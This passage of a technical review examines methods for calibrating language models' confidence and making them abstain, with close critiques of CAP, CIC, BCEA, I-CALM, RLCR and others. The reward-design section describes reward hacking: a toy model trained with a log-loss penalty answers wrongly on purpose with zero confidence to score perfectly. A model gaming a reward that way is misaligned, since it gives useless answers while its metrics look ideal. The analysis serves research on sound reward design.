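CAP raised accuracy on most datasets but lowered it sharply for both Qwen models on HaluSum. Qwen-14B scored 57.6 percent with CAP and 64.2 percent with LAC, and Qwen-7B scored 47.8 percent with CAP and 52.9 percent with LAC. Yi-34B improved on the same dataset, from 81.0 percent with LAC to 83.1 percent with CAP.

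The coverage figures are not directly comparable, because CAP's abstentions can count towards its coverage. Tayebati and colleagues include cases where the system "successfully avoids making an incorrect explicit guess". LLaVA-v1.6-34B abstained on 12.8 percent of AI2D questions, and its coverage was 95.5 percent. If all those abstentions counted towards coverage, the system returned the right answer, alone or in a set, on only 82.7 percent of questions.

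CAP's coverage fell below the 90 percent target in two of the appendix results, at 89.5 and 89.8 percent, although Tayebati and colleagues say it met the target every time. Such small shortfalls could easily be due to chance, and so could most of the shortfalls for which they criticize LAC, whose average coverage stayed close to 90 percent.

### Different errors from the same probabilities

For LLaVA-v1.6-34B on MMBench, ECE was 0.128 with APS and 0.074 with LAC, although both methods used the same probabilities from the model. If ECE had compared the model's confidence in its top answer with whether that answer was right, the two values would have been identical. The trial must therefore have calculated ECE from the prediction sets in some way.

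Scoring a set of answers requires a confidence for the set and a rule for grading it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a method returns the first two. Over many such questions, the set contains the right answer 80 percent of the time. Tayebati and colleagues describe a fractional rule for accuracy, under which a set of two earns half a point if it contains the right answer, so the average grade is 0.4.

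| Confidence assigned to the set | Gap if containing the right answer counts as correct | Gap with fractional credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top option's probability, 0.5 | 0.3 too low | 0.1 too high |
| Sum of the two probabilities, 0.8 | none | 0.4 too high |

The same calibrated model can have an ECE of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the scoring rule. The paper does not give the number of bins or the confidence assigned to sets or abstentions.

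It is also unclear which grading rule produced the published figures. With APS, Yi-34B reportedly reached 95.2 percent accuracy on HellaSwag with an average set size of 3.03 out of six options. Under fractional credit, accuracy at that set size could not exceed 66 percent, even in the best case, where every set contains either one option or all six. The paper's definition of set size excludes single predictions, which could explain the mismatch, but several of LAC's averages are exactly 1.0000, so they must include sets with one option. At least one of the two definitions, of accuracy or of set size, does not match the tables.

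The ECE may be computed from yet another accuracy figure. For Llama-2 7B on HaluSum, APS had a reported accuracy of 61 percent and an ECE of 0.618. A system that is right 61 percent of the time and always overconfident can have an ECE of at most 0.39. An ECE of 0.618 would require severe underconfidence on many of the right answers, so it was more likely computed from a different accuracy figure.

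### Where LAC gave only one answer

In four of the 30 main comparisons, LAC returned one option for essentially every question, so its ECE there should be close to the model's ordinary ECE, without the complications of grading sets of several options.

| Model and dataset | ECE with APS | ECE with LAC | ECE with CAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-34B, HellaSwag | 0.111 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Yi-34B, CosmosQA | 0.155 | 0.103 | 0.099 |
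| Qwen-14B, HellaSwag | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| Qwen-14B, CosmosQA | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.027 |

CAP's ECE was almost the same as LAC's in all four cases, ranging from 2 percent higher to 14 percent lower. APS returned about three options per question in these cases, and its ECE was 0.05 to 0.07 higher than LAC's. In the other 26 comparisons, where LAC returned some larger sets, CAP's ECE was 44 to 93 percent lower than LAC's.

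This pattern suggests that much of CAP's advantage comes from how the trial scored the baselines' sets. The evidence isn't conclusive because these were also the easiest questions, with accuracies above 91 percent. A well-calibrated model leaves less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the result for Yi-34B on CosmosQA, where the ECE was about 0.10 with both methods.

Set size alone doesn't explain the results either. CAP's sets were usually larger than LAC's, yet its ECE was lower. The random choice of outcome, the abstentions and the confidence assigned to each kind of output may all have contributed, and the published tables don't separate their effects.

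### How much abstention can explain

CAP could also lower ECE by withholding the answers whose confidence is furthest off, but this cannot fully explain the results for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. On ScienceQA, the model abstained on only 6.1 percent of questions with CAP, yet its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.114 with LAC.

The gap between confidence and accuracy can never exceed 1, so abstaining on 6.1 percent of the questions can lower the calibration error by at most 0.061. LAC's error of 0.114 would fall to no less than 0.053, even if the trial counted every abstention as perfectly calibrated. If the trial excluded abstentions from the average, the minimum would be slightly higher. Some of the difference between LAC's error and CAP's must therefore come from how the trial scored the questions that CAP answered.

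If the model's ordinary ECE was well below 0.114, abstention might explain more of the gap between that ECE and 0.031. But then the scoring of LAC's sets would have inflated the baseline, and the model's own calibration error would have fallen by less than reported.

The paper does not report the ECE of the model's top answers, either on all questions or on those CAP answered. It also does not compare CAP with a plain confidence threshold at the same answer rate, or with temperature scaling, although it mentions temperature scaling as a way to refine confidence.

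### Training on the test questions

The published algorithm calculates the reward on test samples, which requires knowing their right answers. Good practice would be to train the policy on one set of questions, compute its thresholds on another and measure the results on a third. The paper does not describe how the data were divided.

In the tables, all 50 coverage figures for LAC and APS on the text datasets are multiples of 0.02 percent, as they would be with 5,000 test questions. That is half of each dataset, which leaves the other half for calibration. These figures do not show whether the policy was trained on the same 5,000 questions used for the final results.

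Tayebati's code repository (2025) lists separate scripts for training and evaluating the policy, but its README does not describe the data splits or the ECE calculation. If the test questions did guide the training, the effect on ECE was probably small, because one pair of values for α and β leaves little room to memorize thousands of answers. The effect on the coverage guarantee is more serious in principle, because the usual proof assumes that the error level does not depend on the test answers.

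### The case for CAP

Tayebati and colleagues report AUARC and AUROC as well as ECE. AUARC measures accuracy as a system withholds more of its least confident outputs, and CAP had the highest AUARC in all 30 main comparisons. For Yi-34B, average AUARC rose from 0.862 with APS to 0.970 with CAP. Average AUROC was also higher with CAP for all six main models. Improvements across so many models and datasets are unlikely to be due to chance.

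These measures share ECE's weakness, however, because LAC and APS also score differently on them despite using identical probabilities. The headline AUROC gain of 22.19 percentage points came from LLaVA-v1.6-7B on OODCV-VQA, where AUROC rose from 0.342 with APS to 0.564 with CAP. That is a change from worse than chance to only slightly better than chance. For Qwen-14B on HaluSum, AUROC rose from 0.127 with LAC to 0.351 with CAP, so even with CAP, correct outputs tended to have lower confidence than wrong ones.

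Tayebati and colleagues warn that learned policies may overfit, abstain in a biased way or weaken the conformal guarantee, and that they depend on a well-chosen reward. They recommend testing policies on separate data and designing rewards that respect conformal principles.

### The revised version

The revised paper, *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), appeared at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in December 2025. In its abstract, *CAP* claims a reduction in calibration error of "over 70%". The policy now sets the error level separately for each question.

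This flexibility is a problem for the usual guarantee, whose proof needs an error level fixed in advance. The revision instead gives a result called Policy-Calibrated Coverage, which ensures that the coverage measured for a learned policy is a reliable estimate of its true coverage. It does not ensure that true coverage reaches the target, as ordinary conformal coverage does. A policy with true coverage of 80 percent would have measured coverage close to 80 percent and still miss a 90 percent target.

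Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, is an example of this kind of result. With 1,000 new questions, measured coverage is within about 4 percentage points of the true value with 95 percent probability. Measured coverage of 95 percent would then be good evidence that the policy meets a 90 percent target, but 91 percent would not. The bound requires questions that were not used to train the policy. Neither kind of result concerns ECE.

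A stronger guarantee is possible when the error level varies. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) also train a neural network to choose the level for each example. They build their sets from e-values, a statistical measure of evidence that remains valid when the level depends on the data. Training only for small sets would drive coverage to zero, so they add a penalty whose strength the user chooses.

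*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, 2026), a review of 106 studies, compares CAP with other conformal methods. On MMLU with a 90 percent coverage target, CAP ranked seventh of nine methods for small prediction sets, and its coverage was about 2 points above the target. The review's table of these methods lists coverage and set size but not ECE, so it does not test the calibration claim.

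The revision also extends CAP to free-form text. The system splits a long answer into separate claims and removes those it rates as too uncertain. The policy sets the strictness for each answer, because removing more claims makes the text more reliable but less detailed. Ashby and colleagues report that CAP kept 75.2 percent of the claims on average across three datasets. They list its factuality as 90 percent, the target level, and note that the CAP paper does not tabulate the measured values.

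## Trials of other ways to abstain on calibrated confidence

CAP leaves the model unchanged and selects what to return after the model has scored the options. Other methods use a threshold with a statistical guarantee, change the prompt or train the model to abstain. Most of their trials measured the error rate among answered questions rather than ECE, so they give only indirect evidence about calibration. The main exceptions are I-CALM, which changes the prompt, and RLCR, which trains a model to state calibrated confidence.

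### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proposes a confidence-interval rule called CIC. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate among answered questions. For each candidate threshold, CIC computes an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, as in the procedure of Angelopoulos and Bates described earlier. It then picks the threshold that keeps the most answers among those whose bound is within the target. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable.

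The difference lies in how the proof handles the search over thresholds. Each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck, so with K candidates Dong and Shinnou divide the allowed failure probability δ by K. In the earlier example, with 4 errors in 200 answers and δ = 0.1, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound for a single threshold was about 4 percent. With 20 candidates it rises to about 6 percent, which would fail a 5 percent target. A simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality is

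observed error rate + √(ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2 × number of answers))

This gives 9.6 percent for the same data with a single threshold, so it leads to more abstention.

Dong and Shinnou dropped the division by K in their experiments. They say they used fixed-sequence testing instead, which tries thresholds in order and needs no correction because it stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm tries every calibration score as a threshold, without stopping at a failure, and keeps the most lenient one that passes, so neither argument covers it.

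The tests covered seven open models and two question sets, with semantic entropy as the uncertainty score. Semantic entropy groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. The table gives the results for TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, using the exact bound and averaged over random splits of the data.

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | 5% target: answer rate, error rate | 10% target: answer rate, error rate |
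| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 71.6%, 4.2% | 93.7%, 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 39.0%, 3.7% | 83.3%, 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 23.8%, 3.8% | 51.7%, 8.6% |

The averages leave out splits in which no threshold passed, which were 34 of 100 for Qwen2.5 3B at the 5 percent target. An average below the target also doesn't show how often individual splits exceeded it. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, Qwen2.5 7B's error rate at the 10 percent target averaged 9.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so roughly one split in eight probably exceeded the target.

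As with the schedule puzzles, the guarantee depends on the grading. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its sentence-similarity score against the reference reached 0.6, and under this grading Qwen2.5 7B was wrong on 12.5 percent of all questions. Zhang and colleagues graded with a language model and found Qwen2.5 7B wrong on 22 percent of the TriviaQA answers that remained after they used semantic entropy to remove the most uncertain 27 percent. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but lenient grading probably explains some of it.

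Like the earlier bounds, CIC does not need a calibrated score, and Dong and Shinnou did not measure ECE. Wang, Duan and colleagues seek the same kind of guarantee in *COIN*.

### Confidence from the model's internal representations

In Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention, the user chooses the answer rate instead of the error rate. With 999 calibration questions and a target answer rate of 70 percent, the threshold is the 700th-lowest uncertainty score. A new question then has a 70 percent chance of scoring at or below the threshold, and so being answered, by the same ranking argument as ordinary conformal prediction.

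Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, also give a lower bound on accuracy among answered questions. It rests on Bayes' rule:

accuracy among answered questions = overall accuracy × share of right answers kept ÷ answer rate

A model that is right on 60 percent of questions will be right on about 81 percent of those it answers if the threshold keeps 70 percent of all its answers and 95 percent of its right ones. Xu, Chen and colleagues call the bound a finite-sample guarantee, but their proof treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. With one calibration question, the measured accuracy would be either 0 or 100 percent. With 1,000 questions, it is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points, so the bound is a good approximation but not a strict guarantee.

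The formula also shows that, at a fixed answer rate, accuracy improves only if the threshold keeps more of the right answers. That depends on how well the confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, so most of the work goes into improving the signal.

Each layer of a language model updates the vector that represents the current token. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP, which researchers believe holds much of the model's factual knowledge, adds its own update. The method measures how much the MLP contributes to the new vector and how far the vector turns. It measures the turn because lengthening a vector without changing its direction leaves the ranking of possible next tokens unchanged. It also compares the vector's direction with the average direction for questions the model got right and the average for those it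 got wrong.

These measurements across all layers give each token two distances, one from typical correct answers and one from typical wrong answers. A classifier built from decision trees combines the two distances with the token's original probability to produce a new confidence.

In tests on three small models and six question sets, no other signal had a higher AUROC than the new one. For Gemma 3 4B, the new signal reached 0.86 on questions about common misconceptions, while the best of eight others reached 0.70. On CommonsenseQA, the lead was only 0.72 to 0.71. Xu, Chen and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 75.0 percent on answered questions, but that figure depends on the models' initial accuracy and how many questions they answered.

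Despite the method's name, the trial reports ranking measures and accuracy, not ECE or the Brier score, so it doesn't show whether answers with a new confidence of 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time. The comparison also favours the new signal, because 80 percent of each dataset was used to fit it, while most of the other methods need no labelled answers. Adding the same tree classifier to the other methods often made them worse, but such a classifier can learn little from a single score. A better test would include a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal vectors.

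### Examining the picture again

Some uncertainty about an image comes from not looking closely enough. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Budgeted Conformal Evidence Acquisition (BCEA), a method for vision-language models. BCEA can examine an image again before it withholds a claim such as "there is a kite". Its basic score is the average log-probability of the claim's tokens given the image, minus their average log-probability given an all-black image. A true claim should lose more probability than a false one when the black image replaces the real one.

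On 1,440 claims scored by LLaVA-1.5 7B, a threshold on this score had to withhold 82 percent of the claims so that no more than 5 percent of the rest were false. The test was harsher than ordinary use because half the claims were false by design, compared with 20.6 percent of the object claims sampled from the model's own captions.

BCEA asserts claims with high scores and withholds those with low ones. For borderline claims, it scores five overlapping crops of the image and keeps the highest score. A crop can make a small object, such as a kite, easier to recognize. But taking the maximum never lowers a score and also raises the scores of false claims, so a threshold chosen on the original scores becomes too lenient.

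The remedy is to run the whole procedure, including the crops, on the calibration claims and choose the threshold from the resulting scores. In one example with a 10 percent target, this moved the threshold from 0.16 to 0.49. The definition of "borderline" also has to be fixed in advance, because deriving it from the calibration claims would treat those claims differently from new ones.

The table shows the share of claims asserted at three target rates of false claims. The numbers in brackets are the share of 300 random splits in which the rate of false claims on the test half exceeded the target.

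| Method | 5% target | 10% target | 20% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No second look, with guarantee | 14% (0%) | 23% (0%) | 28% (0%) |
| BCEA, with guarantee | 6% (0%) | 32% (0%) | 42% (0%) |
| BCEA, no correction for trying many thresholds | 32% (21%) | 43% (11%) | 52% (16%) |
| Second look, old threshold | 47% (100%) | 60% (100%) | 80% (100%) |

When it kept the old threshold, the system missed the target in every split. With recalibration, a second look increased the number of claims the system asserted at the 10 and 20 percent targets but reduced it at 5 percent, the target that motivated the method. The drop is partly due to a larger search. BCEA chooses among seven definitions of "borderline" as well as 17 thresholds, and each extra option makes the correction stricter. Under an equally strict correction, the system without a second look would assert only 4 percent of claims.

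The uncorrected version uses the same shortcut as CIC's published algorithm. It allowed for a 10 percent chance of failure but exceeded the target in 11 to 21 percent of splits, although chance differences in the test half explain some of these cases.

BCEA gained less on claims from the model's own captions. At the 10 percent target it asserted 34 percent of them, compared with 24 percent without a second look. At 20 percent the two rates were almost equal, and at 5 percent neither method could assert any claims.

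Cropping doesn't help with a claim such as "the ball is left of the person", since both objects are plainly visible. BCEA instead mirrors the image, which makes a true claim false, and checks whether the claim's probability drops. This raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.77 on 996 left-or-right claims. Turning images upside down to test "above" and "below" left AUROC at 0.50, probably because the model handles upside-down scenes poorly.

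The trial did not measure calibration error. BCEA's score is a difference between log-probabilities, and the method does not convert it into a probability of being right.

### Making an answer less specific

Withholding an answer discards whatever the model got right. Conformal Linguistic Calibration, which Jiang, Liu and Van Durme proposed in 2025, instead rewrites an uncertain answer in less specific terms. Suppose a model, asked ten times what year a bridge opened, answers 1932 five times, 1933 twice, 1936 twice and 1951 once. Its confidence is 0.5 in "1932" but 0.9 in "the 1930s".

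A vague answer works like a prediction set, because "the 1930s" covers ten possible years. The method can therefore use conformal calibration to decide how vague an answer must be to reach a chosen level of factual accuracy. The guarantee covers the truth of the rewritten claims, not the accuracy of any confidence attached to them. Like a prediction set, an answer can be correct but too broad to be useful, such as "some time after 1800".

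### Asking for abstention in the prompt

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes only the prompt, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The prompt asks for an answer and a stated confidence, and it states a score for each outcome. In the main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 70 percent. The prompt also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. The scores are not used to train the model.

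After every abstention, the researchers send a second request that requires the model to give its best guess and a confidence. They can then calculate ECE on all questions as well as on the answered ones, and check whether the withheld answers would have been wrong. The table compares I-CALM with a plain threshold on stated confidence, using GPT-5 mini (an earlier OpenAI model) and PopQA (a set of questions about obscure facts). The model answered 56.4 percent of the questions under each method.

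| Measure | Confidence threshold | I-CALM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate among answered questions | 32.3% | 35.5% |
| ECE on answered questions | 0.202 | 0.147 |
| ECE on all questions | 0.172 | 0.104 |
| Brier score on all questions | 0.218 | 0.186 |

I-CALM improved the model's calibration but made it slightly worse at selecting which answers to withhold. ECE on all questions, including those withheld, was about 40 percent lower with I-CALM, so selection alone cannot explain the improvement. Accuracy on the full set was also slightly lower, so the prompt must have improved calibration by changing the model's stated confidences.

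With both methods, ECE was higher on answered questions than on all questions. Abstention lowered the error rate but removed the better-calibrated answers, as it did for the invented System E.

Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the quality of abstention across three models by an average of 28.7 percent over the strongest baseline with the same answer rate. They measure quality as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. GPT-5 mini was the exception, scoring 0.444 with I-CALM and 0.482 with the threshold. Simply telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain had erratic effects. GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent of questions, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 percent.

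### Training a model to state honest confidence

RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", leaves the decision to abstain until after training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced it as a change to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model states a confidence with each answer, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

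Here "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The remaining reward, p², rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. At p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 for a stated confidence of 1.

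Honesty is also optimal with a log-loss penalty, but that reward has a loophole. An honest answer then earns, on average,

p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. On any question harder than that, the model does better by giving an answer it is certain is wrong.

In a toy experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model had to predict one of several options and could also name an invalid one. When trained with the log penalty, it named the invalid option with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question. Its accuracy was zero, but its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00. When trained with the Brier penalty, it had an accuracy of 34.4 percent, an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22. Stating a confidence of 34.4 percent for every prediction would have given a Brier score of 0.226,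 so despite the low ECE, the model's confidence did little to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones on this task.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the Brier penalty's safety to the fact that it can never exceed 1, but the penalty's weight also matters. If the penalty counts double, as in VL-Calibration, an honest answer earns p × (2p − 1) from these two terms, which is negative when p is below 0.5. This reopens the loophole for hard questions. VL-Calibration's accuracy still rose during training, so its models evidently did not exploit the loophole widely.

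In the VL-Calibration trial described earlier, which used more realistic questions, RLCR cut the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter model from 0.421 to 0.167, and accuracy rose substantially. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward as RLCR but has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

### Rewards that set a price on errors

Other rewards train the decision to abstain directly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives the model a threshold t with each question and uses the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, with every score multiplied by 1 − t. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t and an abstention scores 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when p, the probability of being correct, is above t.

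The reward is closely related to RLCR's. Imagine a model that answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, and average its reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

average reward = ½ × (correct − (confidence − correct)²)

This is exactly half of RLCR's reward. For a correct answer with a confidence of 0.6, both quantities equal 0.42. RLCR therefore in effect trains a model for every threshold, so the operator can choose one later.

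TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets a single break-even point of 50 percent. If the reward for abstaining is a instead of 0, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + a) ÷ 2. Setting a to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore move the break-even point to 25, 50 and 75 percent. Yet in the earlier retraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B answered 52, 51 and 47 percent of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at these three values.

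Models abstain more when an abstention scores higher than an error, but the change was abrupt. Qwen2.5 7B answered almost everything when errors and abstentions both scored −1. Its answer rate dropped sharply when abstentions scored −0.9, although answering still had the higher expected score on any question it had more than a 5 percent chance of getting right.

One reason for this behaviour is that these algorithms learn by sampling several responses to a question and comparing their rewards. If every response is an answer, raising the threshold t lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison is unchanged. The threshold affects learning only when the samples include both answers and abstentions.

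*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested four versions of this training on the open model Qwen3-14B, with three runs of each. Making the reward depend on the requested threshold, rather than on a fixed threshold of 0.75, raised the average score on TriviaQA by 0.036. The 99 percent interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, so the experiment did not establish a benefit.

### A learned selector against a confidence filter

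The same study obtained clearer results by leaving Qwen3-14B unchanged and training a separate selector to judge its answers. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer labelled right or wrong. The baseline was a filter that used the original model's P(True). The study calibrated both with logistic scaling on 500 more TriviaQA questions, and each system answered only if its confidence exceeded the threshold.

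| Questions and threshold | Filter: answer rate | Filter: error rate | Selector: answer rate | Selector: error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

Averaged over both thresholds, the selector raised the answer rate on TriviaQA from 20.2 to 30.9 percent, and the error rate over all given answers fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. Nearly all the extra answers came at the threshold of 0.85, where the filter answered only two of 2,000 questions. The comparison is fairer at 0.65, where the answer rates almost match and the selector cut the error rate by 6.8 points.

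The study reports Brier scores, which partly reflect calibration, instead of ECE. Logistic scaling lowered the filter's Brier score on TriviaQA from 0.314 to 0.189. The whole improvement came from better calibration, because scaling left the ranking unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.779. After scaling, the selector had a lower Brier score than the filter (0.154) and a higher AUROC (0.852), so at least part of its advantage probably came from better ranking.

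Calibration on TriviaQA did not carry over to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Both systems did worse there than always abstaining, which scores 0 under the scoring used as the training reward. The selector averaged −0.012 and the filter −0.031. The filter's answers at the lower threshold all had a confidence above 0.65, but only 37 percent of them were right, which implies an ECE of at least 0.28 on those answers. The same calculation gives at least 0.10 for the selector.

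Strict grading made the selector's score look worse than it was. The study counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed reference answer, and a review of 75 NQ-Open responses found 19 correct answers that this rule had marked wrong. With those labels corrected, the score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to distinguish the selector from always abstaining.

The selector also took less time to train than the answering model. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours. The best reinforcement learning version averaged 0.009 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.042 for the selector.

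### Better answers or better withholding

Training a model to abstain can lower its error rate in two ways: the model may answer more questions correctly, or it may choose better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by comparing each trained model with its starting version:

wrong answers given = wrong answers before − net answers corrected − wrong answers withheld

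Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 25 of them wrong. The system gives the other 70 answers, and 25 of them (36 percent) are wrong. If training also corrects four of those 25, only 21 (30 percent) are wrong, although the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

One study compared TruthRL with thresholds on the starting model's confidence, set to answer the same share of questions, across three models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions the TruthRL-trained models declined to answer, 84.3 percent were ones the starting model had got wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy did about as well, at 84.6 percent, while one on token probabilities reached only 59.5 percent. TruthRL still had a lower overall error rate than the semantic entropy threshold because it had learned to answer more questions correctly, with net corrections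 averaging 5.1 percent of the questions it answered.

That result suggested training for accuracy alone and leaving abstention to an external threshold, a method Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. Training gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Afterwards, a confidence estimator scores each answer, and the system withholds those that score below the threshold. Their best estimator overall was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal state.

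The table gives average error rates among answered questions, with the answer rate matched in each row. R-Tuning uses worked examples to teach a model to say whether it is sure. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the value of abstaining during training.

| Abstention training | Its error rate | Starting model with probe | TAPS with probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
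| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The probe beat R-Tuning and UCPO without any retraining of the answering model. TAPS beat TruthRL by a smaller margin, with an average lead of 1.5 points over three versions of TruthRL's reward. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points. On the other two models, TAPS was worse by 0.3 points on average. Its main advantage over TruthRL is its adjustable answer rate.

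Training for accuracy raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and question set, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often weakened the model's own confidence signals, lowering the AUROC of token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy. The losses in AUROC were substantial for Llama 3.1 8B and mostly modest for the two Qwen models. Averaged over all answer rates, error rates still fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, question set and estimator, because the gain in accuracy usually outweighed these losses.

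These figures measure ranking and error rates, not ECE, so they don't show whether the training also made the models overconfident. The probe held up better than the other signals because Zhang and colleagues refitted it on the trained model's internal states. An estimator fitted before such training may no longer suit the model.

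## Released models and data unlike the calibration set

Most of the experiments so far used open models, whose probabilities and internal states researchers can inspect. For commercial models, outsiders have only the developer's report and the released model's replies. They can measure how the model behaves but can't determine which part of its training caused that behaviour.

In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed developers' public reports for recent releases from nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure. The review is illustrative rather than exhaustive, and it does not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the benchmarks in these reports already mark each answer right or wrong, so to measure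 calibration, developers would only have to record the model's confidence in each answer as well.

OpenAI could compare GPT-4 before and after post-training because it had both versions. An outsider who compares two commercial models sees the combined effect of differences in size, training data, post-training and hidden instructions.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' public leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, lists each model's accuracy and calibration error. Each model answers a question and states its confidence, and o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, checks the answer against a reference. Scale Labs reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root. With the same bins, it is never lower than ordinary ECE.

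In autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8 percent of the questions right and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points, so the difference must come from the confidence they stated. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 46.1 percent accuracy, had no calibration figure.

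The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures from February 2026 for several older models. The last column below is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. This sum is the highest average confidence the model could have stated, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
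| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 points | 89% |

When the test appeared, every model had an accuracy below 10 percent and a calibration error above 80 points. Higher accuracy alone could explain much of the fall in calibration error since then. A model that states 90 percent confidence in every answer has an error of 82 points if it is right 8 percent of the time, and 35 points if it is right 55 percent of the time. The recent model's error of 20 points also required lower confidence, averaging no more than about 67 percent. The lowest error on the August 2025 version of Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, was 34 points.

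The way the organizers chose the questions makes models look more overconfident than they would in ordinary use. Reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple choice, had done no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9 on 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error 0.9. The effect is weaker for newer models, since the organizers filtered the questions with older ones, but models often share mistakes.

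Faulty reference answers can also raise the measured calibration error. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30 percent of the reference answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's makers partly replicated that finding.

### How often released models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing and does not ask for a confidence. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The model has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A Gemini model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is

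incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not get fully right, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

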